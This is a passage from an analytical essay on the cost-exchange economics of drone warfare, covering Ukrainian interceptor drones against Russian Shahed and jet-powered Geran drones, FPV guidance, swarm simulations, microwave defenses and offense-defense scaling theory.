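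The production figure puts a rough upper limit on the cost per kill. Anokhin counted 47,275 interceptions in 2025. If interceptor drones made 30 percent of them, which is probably generous for a year in which Ukraine was still introducing them, they made about 14,000 kills. If Ukraine had used all 100,000 interceptors to do so, the success rate would be only 14 percent and each kill would have cost about $28,000, still less than a $35,000 Shahed. The real cost is surely much lower, since many of the interceptors must have gone into storage, into training or after Russian reconnaissance drones. The success rates may be inflated, but even then a kill by an interceptor drone would cost less than an ordinary Shahed.

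### Russia switches to jets

Russia responded by making its drones faster. The Geran-2 flies at 150 to 180 kilometers an hour. In early 2025 Russia put a small Chinese jet engine in one and called it the Geran-3, which reached 300 to 350 kilometers an hour but had a shorter range and a smaller warhead (Meduza, *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones*, 2026). Its successors, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, usually cruise at 450 to 500 kilometers an hour and can reach 650 near the target, according to Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee (NV, *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*).

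The speed of jet-powered drones is a problem especially for cheap defenses. An engineer told Rushton (2026), in *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones*, that an ordinary interceptor drone cannot catch a Geran-5 from behind and has to meet it head-on, which is much harder. The jet-powered drones can also fly at four to seven kilometers, above the reach of many gun trucks (Advance.hr, *Ruski plan za novu generaciju udarnih dronova*, 2026). Missiles can still hit them, but Ukraine was trying to save its missiles.

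Russia launched 180 jet drones in all of 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year*. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) found in *A war of drones* that it launched about 1,500 in July 2026 alone. On September 26, Zelensky put that month's count at 2,730, of which Ukraine had stopped about 55 percent.

Ukraine's interception rates then improved. In October it stopped 66 percent of jet drones and 89 percent of conventional Shaheds, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of the 6,473 drones launched that month, which implies that about 60 percent of those launched were jets. In the last full week of November the rates were 77 percent for jets and 91 percent for other drones, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77%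 of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. That week 255 jets and about 70 other drones got past the defenses. On December 6 the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rates at 80 percent for jets and 95 to 100 percent for conventional Shaheds, according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*.

Much of this improvement was expensive. Zelensky said in October that warplanes accounted for 55 to 60 percent of the jet drones downed (Fornusek, 2026, *Over half of Russian jet-powered drones downed by Ukraine's aircraft, Zelensky says*). Drapatyi credited F-16s with 40 percent of the kills in December and said that Ukraine was short of air-to-air missiles, which cost up to $1 million each. Downing a jet drone can cost as little as $2,000 or as much as $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to Mukhina (2026, *Ukraine’s top war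 charity names only way to save*).

Ukraine is deploying cheaper missiles, and by October it was testing five types of fast interceptor drone, according to *Ukraine aims to produce up to 400 interceptor drones* (Taradiuk, 2026). Rakhmanin, who worries about the interceptors' price, said that cheap versions cost $15,000 to $20,000 but ones reliable enough for the job cost $45,000 to $100,000. He may have meant the engine and guidance alone, in which case a complete interceptor would cost more. Russia has two factories for small jet engines and can also buy cheap Chinese engines, while Ukraine can make them only in small numbers.

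### Who pays more for each step

The Nitze criterion compares incremental costs, so it applies to each step in this race. Meduza cites estimates that jet-powered Gerans cost several times as much as the older ones. If a Geran-2 costs $50,000 and a jet version costs three times that, Russia pays an extra $100,000 per drone. If Ukraine then has to use a $1 million missile where interceptor drones had cost $6,000 per kill, it pays an extra $994,000, so the step favors Russia by almost 10 to 1.

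A fast interceptor would change this. Zelensky said that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, citing internal Russian documents that Ukrainian intelligence had obtained (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Ukraine has not published the documents, and Moscow has not confirmed the plan. If Russia spent the full amount on jet drones at $150,000 each, it would get 80,000, or about 6,700 a month. Ukrainian intelligence puts current production at around 3,000 a month. The table shows what it would cost Ukraine to stop 80 percent of the 80,000, assuming each kill takes one missile or 1.67 interceptors.

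| Ukraine's weapon | Cost per kill | Cost-exchange ratio | Cost of 64,000 kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million missile | $1 million | 6.7 | $64 billion |
| $100,000 interceptor | $167,000 | 1.1 | $10.7 billion |
| $45,000 interceptor | $75,000 | 0.5 | $4.8 billion |
| $20,000 interceptor | $33,000 | 0.22 | $2.1 billion |

Ukraine cannot keep up using missiles. The two sides pay about the same if Ukraine uses the most expensive interceptor, and Ukraine regains most of its cost advantage with the cheapest. The $20,000 interceptor might succeed less than 60 percent of the time against a target this fast, but a kill would cost more than the drone only if the success rate fell below about 13 percent.

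It is less clear that the jets are a bargain for Russia. In September about 45 percent of jets got through, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the slower drones, so Russia could pay more than four and a half times as much for a jet without spending more per drone that got through. That break-even multiple fell to about three by October and about two and a half in late November, though Drapatyi's December figures would put it back at four or more. A price of "several times as much" falls somewhere in this range, so Russia may be paying roughly what the extra speed is worth.

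That calculation leaves out the losses drones cause Ukraine even when they hit nothing. Air raid alerts close shops, bridges and offices, and Rushton reported that Ukraine's economy minister put the loss at $45 million for each hour that businesses stop. Each hour costs as much as 11,000 ordinary interceptor drones. Better interceptors would prevent this loss only if they worked so well that people could safely ignore the alerts.

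### FPV drones and the price of a tank

The FPV drones at the front line are far cheaper than Shaheds, but many fail. Jamming cuts the pilot's radio link, wind and rain bring drones down, batteries and detonators malfunction, and pilots miss. Suppose jamming stops 60 percent of the drones, weather and faults stop half of the rest, and pilots miss with half of those that remain. Then only one drone in ten hits its target, and at $500 a drone, each hit costs $5,000.

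A fiber-optic cable makes jamming useless, which in this example raises the hit rate from 10 to 25 percent. At that rate, the drone could cost $1,250 instead of $500 and each hit would still cost $5,000. The real gain would be smaller, because cables can snag or break and this calculation leaves out those failures.

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, compared FPVs with the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. An army can build more than 130 FPVs for the price of one Javelin, and he argued that even if only one in ten succeeds, they have 13 times the effect. This assumes that an FPV hit does as much damage as a Javelin hit. If it takes five FPV hits to destroy a tank, the 13 hits from 130 drones destroy 2.6 tanks, which is still more than the one destroyed by a Javelin. The FPV pilot can also stay hidden, while a Javelin's launch reveals where it was fired from.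 Davis cites reports that FPVs cause half of Russia's T-90 tank losses.

People usually compare the cost of the drones with the cost of the tank. If one drone in ten hits and a tank takes five hits to destroy, the attacker needs 50 drones, which cost $25,000. If the tank is worth $3 million, the attacker destroys $120 of equipment for every dollar spent. The failure rate hardly matters at these prices, since even 5,000 drones would cost less than the tank.

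But 120 to 1 is not a cost-exchange ratio, because the $3 million is the value of the tank the defender loses when the defense fails. A cost-exchange ratio for FPVs would instead use the cost of stopping them with defenses such as jammers, nets, guns or interceptor drones.

If interceptor drones work as well against FPVs as against Shaheds, shooting down an FPV costs the defender about $6,000, 12 times the FPV's price. This is still worthwhile, because in this example each FPV launched at a tank does $60,000 of damage on average. But the attacker can add FPVs for much less than the defender spends to shoot them down.

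Jamming is a better defense because one jammer can stop many drones, and stopping one more costs almost nothing. But jamming does not work against drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable. Against those, defenders have to rely on nets, which cost little but cannot cover a moving army, and on weapons that must hit each drone separately.

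## Whether autonomy favors the attacker or the defender

People use the word autonomy for three different abilities, and each affects the cost exchange in its own way.

The most common form of autonomy is terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone through the last part of its flight after a person picks the target. An FPV pilot flies until the target appears on the screen, then flips a switch to let the software track it and fly the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, describes a guidance module that costs $50 to $100 and was already in serial production.

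Some drones can also choose a target without a person. In May 2025 Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that reportedly found their own targets and attacked without an operator's approval, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Ukrainian commanders and manufacturers say a person still confirms every strike. They also admit this is now an ethical choice, not a technical necessity, as DroneXL, a drone news site, reported in June 2026.

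Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, for example by dividing up targets, so a raid by 500 Shaheds is not a swarm if each one flies its own programmed route. Russian drones flew in test groups of two to six, with wings of different colors so that they could recognize each other. Ukraine had run only small experiments with swarms by the end of 2024. As of late 2026, terminal guidance is in everyday use, a small number of drones pick their own targets, and large swarms still seem to exist only in tests, exercises and simulations.

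### Scharre's case for swarms

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked at the Center for a New American Security, did much to develop the argument that swarms favor the attacker. In *The Coming Swarm* (2014), he argued that large numbers of cheap systems impose costs on an enemy by overwhelming its defenses. He then wrote in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, that the cost-exchange ratio favored attacking missiles over interceptors, so an adversary could saturate American defenses just by buying more missiles. Cheap, expendable drones would make this easier, and software would let one person control many of them.

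Scharre did not think numbers were enough. "A deluge is not a swarm," he wrote in *Unleash the Swarm* (2015). Drones that coordinate could attack from several directions at once, stage feints and reorganize after losses.

Scharre told the Senate in *Future of Warfare* (2015) that missile defense ratios "currently favor the offense" but that new technology could shift the balance either way. His *Counter-Swarm* (2015) lists the defender's options. Machine guns, lasers and other weapons that cost little per shot could destroy drones one at a time. A defending swarm could do the same if it were cheaper or more effective than the attacking one. High-power microwaves could disable a whole swarm at once, and jamming could keep its drones from coordinating. More speculatively, a defender might lure a swarm into a trap or take control of it by hacking.

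Another analyst, Shmuel Shmuel, objected in 2018 that the computing behind swarms would also help the defender. He argued that combining it with old-fashioned anti-aircraft guns would beat swarms cheaply, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018).

Events since then support Scharre on numbers, because Shaheds used up expensive interceptors in the Gulf with little or no coordination. Events also support Shmuel to some extent, since gun trucks became a mainstay of Ukraine's defense. But no war has yet tested large-scale coordination, which Scharre thought was what made swarms special.

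### Guidance and the price of a hit

Suppose a $500 FPV drone hits its target 20 percent of the time, so each hit costs $2,500. If a $50 guidance module raises the hit rate to 60 percent, each hit costs $917.

Ukrainians report an even larger improvement. CSIS found that guidance raised success rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian military organizations and companies, some of which sell guidance systems, not from a published test.

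CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance. Guidance that works 75 percent of the time cuts the cost of a hit to $733, from $1,250 for a pilot who hits 40 percent of the time unaided and from $3,333 for one who hits 15 percent of the time. Most of the weaker pilot's saving comes from reaching the stronger pilot's unaided hit rate.

The Institute for the Study of War collected less favorable accounts. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested guided drones for almost two years called the technology "raw" in May 2025. The drones had trouble following moving targets. FPV cameras could not recognize a target 500 meters away, while CSIS's sources reported locking on from an average of 1 kilometer. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armored vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris.

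This disagreement matters less than it seems to because the guidance module is cheap. A $550 guided drone needs a hit rate of only 22 percent to match the unguided drone's cost of $2,500 per hit. Guidance therefore pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by two percentage points, even if the claimed 70 to 80 percent is far too high.

Autonomous guidance also undermines jamming, the defender's cheapest weapon against FPV drones. The portable jammers that Russia puts around valuable equipment reach about 200 to 300 meters. A drone that locks onto its target from farther away can fly through the jamming without its pilot's control. The defender then has to stop it with nets or shoot it down, as with a drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable.

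Both armies began controlling drones by cable while guidance software was still unreliable. Guidance software is therefore a big improvement over radio control but a smaller one over cable control.

### Fewer pilots and more drones at once

A soldier can learn to use a guided drone in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, while flying an ordinary FPV takes extensive practice. Guidance also increases the number of hits each pilot can make. A pilot who flies ten missions a day makes two hits at a 20 percent success rate and six at 60 percent. If software let the same pilot supervise three drones at a time, the daily total would rise to 18.

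Long-range attacks still take a lot of labor. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that strikes Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he usually gets a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission. The drone flies parts of the route by itself, but a person mostly steers the final approach.

The more drones an attacker can launch at once, the more easily it can saturate the defense. Suppose a defense can engage 20 drones during one attack and stops 90 percent of those it engages. If 20 drones come, two get through. If 40 come, the defense still stops only 18, so 22 get through, which is 11 times as many.

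| Drones sent | Drones the defense can engage | Drones that get through | Attacker's cost per hit at $35,000 a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2 | $350,000 |
| 40 | 20 | 22 | about $64,000 |
| 40 | 40 | 4 | $350,000 |

The attacker doesn't need a swarm to make forty Shaheds arrive together if the crews time the launches well. Coordination between drones mainly helps the ones that survive. If five get through and each picks one of ten targets at random, they hit about 4.1 different targets on average, compared with five if they divide up the targets. Feints and attacks from several sides might help more, but it is hard to say how much.

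A guided drone flying alone needs no radio link on its final approach, but drones that coordinate by radio again give the defender a signal to jam. Scharre pointed out that drones could coordinate by watching each other instead, as birds in a flock do. This is harder to jam, though smoke could still block their view. The colored wings on the Russian drones may be an early attempt at visual coordination.

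### What automation does for the defender

Defenders want automation to let them engage twice as many drones, as in the last row of the table, ideally without twice as many crews.

SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, makes an interceptor drone called the P1-SUN that costs about $1,000. The company trained its targeting software on more than 10,000 videos of real Shahed interceptions. DroneXL, drawing on a New York Times report, described a demonstration in which the software spotted a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have. The pilot let go of the controls, the interceptor steered itself toward the target, and the pilot pressed a button to strike. By June 2026, SkyFall had counted dozens of AI-assisted hits since November, among thousands of interceptions overall. That count doesn't include the number of AI-assisted attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated.

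Better guidance for interceptor drones would reduce leakage, the share of attacking drones that get through, much more than it would improve the cost-exchange ratio, which already favors the defender. Suppose it raises the price of an interceptor from $1,000 to $1,100 and the success rate from 60 to 80 percent. The cost of a kill then falls from $1,667 to $1,375, a saving of less than $300 when the attacking drone costs $35,000. With two tries at each drone, leakage falls from 16 to 4 percent, which raises the attacker's cost per hit from about $219,000 to $875,000.

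Automation would also reduce the number of pilots the defender needs. Each pilot handles one interception at a time, and Ukraine can't train enough skilled pilots to fly the 50,000 interceptors a month that SkyFall says it can build.

In June 2026 Ukraine tried a more automated interceptor drone against Shaheds near Kharkiv. Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said it automated 95 percent of the process, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). That figure describes how much of the work the software does, not how often it succeeds. The operator picks a target with one click, the drone flies to it, and software recognizes the target and homes in. DroneXL identifies the maker as the startup MaXon and puts the price at roughly $3,500.

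DroneXL asks whether a person can still approve each shot when hundreds of Shaheds arrive together. Against slow drones, this looks manageable. An operator who takes 10 seconds per target needs about 17 minutes to approve 100 targets. A Shahed flies about 50 kilometers in that time, so the defense needs early detection or several operators. Four operators would cut the distance to 12 or 13 kilometers. A jet-powered drone would fly almost 140 kilometers in 17 minutes, so jets create much more pressure to remove the person from the approval step.

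Defenders also have to decide which weapon should engage which drone. Pettyjohn and Campbell found that American forces still identify and engage drones largely by hand, and that sorting out false radar tracks and telling friend from foe takes a lot of operators' time. They recommend using software to speed this up. But automation played a role when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, as Scharre told the Senate.

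### Simulated swarms

Assigning interceptors to attackers well can make a large difference, at least in simulation. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, simulated 8 to 12 drones attacking several targets defended by 10 to 16 interceptors. There were always at least as many interceptors as attackers, and the defense succeeded only if it stopped every attacker.

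When each interceptor chased the nearest attacker, the defense stopped 80 percent of evasive attackers on average but succeeded in only 14.6 percent of trials. Several interceptors could chase the same drone while another got through. A rule that gave full credit for sending one interceptor after an attacker, but only a tenth as much for sending a second, raised the success rate to 94.6 percent.

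Allen then used game theory. The software planned for attackers who would respond as well as they could to the interceptors' moves, and looked for a pair of plans, one for each side, that neither side could improve on by changing only its own moves. This raised the success rate to 96.8 percent.

That last step removed about 41 percent of the remaining failures, but most of the improvement came from spreading the interceptors out, which competent human controllers would also try to do.

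Allen's assumptions also helped the defender. The interceptors were about 50 percent faster than the attackers. A central controller could track every drone and communicate with every interceptor at all times. The attackers dodged at preset moments and could not detect the interceptors. Allen left out attackers faster than the interceptors because the model could not simulate them realistically. The results therefore do not apply when jet-powered drones face slower interceptors.

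The defenders did worse in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Naval Postgraduate School that simulated drones shooting at each other. In one run, each side had 40 drones with the same speed and weapons, but the attackers won because their software gave them better tactics. The defenders flew straight at the middle of the attacking swarm, while the attackers flew around them, destroyed them all, and then destroyed the target.

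Across many runs, the outcome changed sharply around a critical number of defenders. The formula Clark and colleagues fitted to their results implies that, with equal weapons, the defense needs about 1.65 drones per attacker. Doubling the defenders' rate of fire reduces this to about 1.1. A defending drone that fires twice as fast is therefore worth buying only if it costs less than about 1.5 times as much as the slower one.

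The range of the defenders' weapons mattered even more. Below a certain range, the attacking swarm became as hard to stop as one 10 to 100 times larger. Interceptor drones that have to ram their targets effectively have no weapon range, but this may matter less against Shaheds, most of which neither dodge interceptors nor shoot back. The simulated defenders also used a crude tactic, and the researchers have not checked these results against real drones.

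### Why microwaves look attractive against swarms

Pettyjohn and Campbell's team at the Center for a New American Security studied the same problem in a tabletop exercise with human players. Three teams planned American defenses 42 days into a war over Taiwan, when both sides had run down their stocks of long-range missiles and interceptors. The organizers scripted six Chinese drone attacks, three against Marines on the small Japanese island of Yonaguni and three against air bases in the Philippines.

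The last attack on Yonaguni was a swarm of about 220 FPV drones that could reorganize itself after losses. Unmanned boats launched 200 fast drones with 3-pound bombs and five larger drones that each carried four more FPVs.

The Marines had ample defenses against the first two attacks. But Pettyjohn and Campbell concluded that weapons that stop drones one by one will fail against a large enough swarm, because they either run out of ammunition or can't re-aim fast enough. If interceptor drones work 60 percent of the time, stopping all 220 drones would take about 367 interceptors. At $2,500 each, these would cost about $917,000, which the United States could easily afford, but launching and guiding them all before the swarm arrived would be much harder.

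A high-power microwave weapon avoids this problem by damaging the electronics of many drones at once. Stopping one more drone costs almost nothing if it is already in the beam, so microwave weapons do extremely well by the Nitze criterion. Pettyjohn and Campbell call them the only effective way to defeat whole swarms of small drones at once.

But microwave weapons work only at very short range, so they have to be the last layer of a defense. China could harden some of its drones against microwaves, and missiles that home in on electromagnetic emissions could destroy the weapons. Distance was also a problem in the Philippine half of the exercise, where the bases were about 100 miles apart and the defenders did not have enough equipment to cover them all.

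The exercise can't show how well microwaves would work in battle. Nobody played China, so the attacks could not adapt to the defense. Pettyjohn and Campbell also warn of false confidence in counter-drone prototypes, because the Pentagon often tests them against unrealistic drones and uses low-fidelity tests for electromagnetic weapons.

### Does more investment eventually favor the defense?

In their 2019 paper *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens when both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, more investment favors the attacker at first, then the defender as investment keeps growing.

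A simplified version of their cyberattack model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find the same share of them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses. On average, that leaves the attacker nine usable flaws if each side finds 10 percent, 25 if each finds half, and nine again if each finds 90 percent.

In some parts of drone defense, an attacker with more drones should be able to find and exploit more gaps when the defender has few sensors and gun crews. That advantage should disappear once the defender has enough sensors and crews to cover every route.

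The comparison doesn't hold for interceptors, because a program has a limited number of flaws but a factory can always build more drones. In the saturation example, doubling both sides lets four drones through instead of two, and doubling them again lets eight through, so the damage grows even though the defender still stops 90 percent. To reverse this, the defender has to buy something that works against many drones at once, such as microwave weapons, or enough capacity for a second try at each drone.

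In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, published in 2022, Antonio Calcara and four co-authors studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones had not given the attacker a general advantage. They argued that air defenses and electronic warfare could defeat drones, and that success depended on skill at hiding from the enemy and finding it. This last point applies to cheap drones too, because a gun truck or an interceptor drone is useless if nobody detects the target in time.

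However, much of their evidence concerns larger, reusable drones such as the Turkish TB2, which have to survive to be worth their price. If a $5 million drone has a 50% chance of being shot down on each flight, each flight costs $2.5 million on average, and few armies would keep flying it. But Russia expects to lose every Shahed it launches, and has kept launching them for years even though Ukraine stops most of them.
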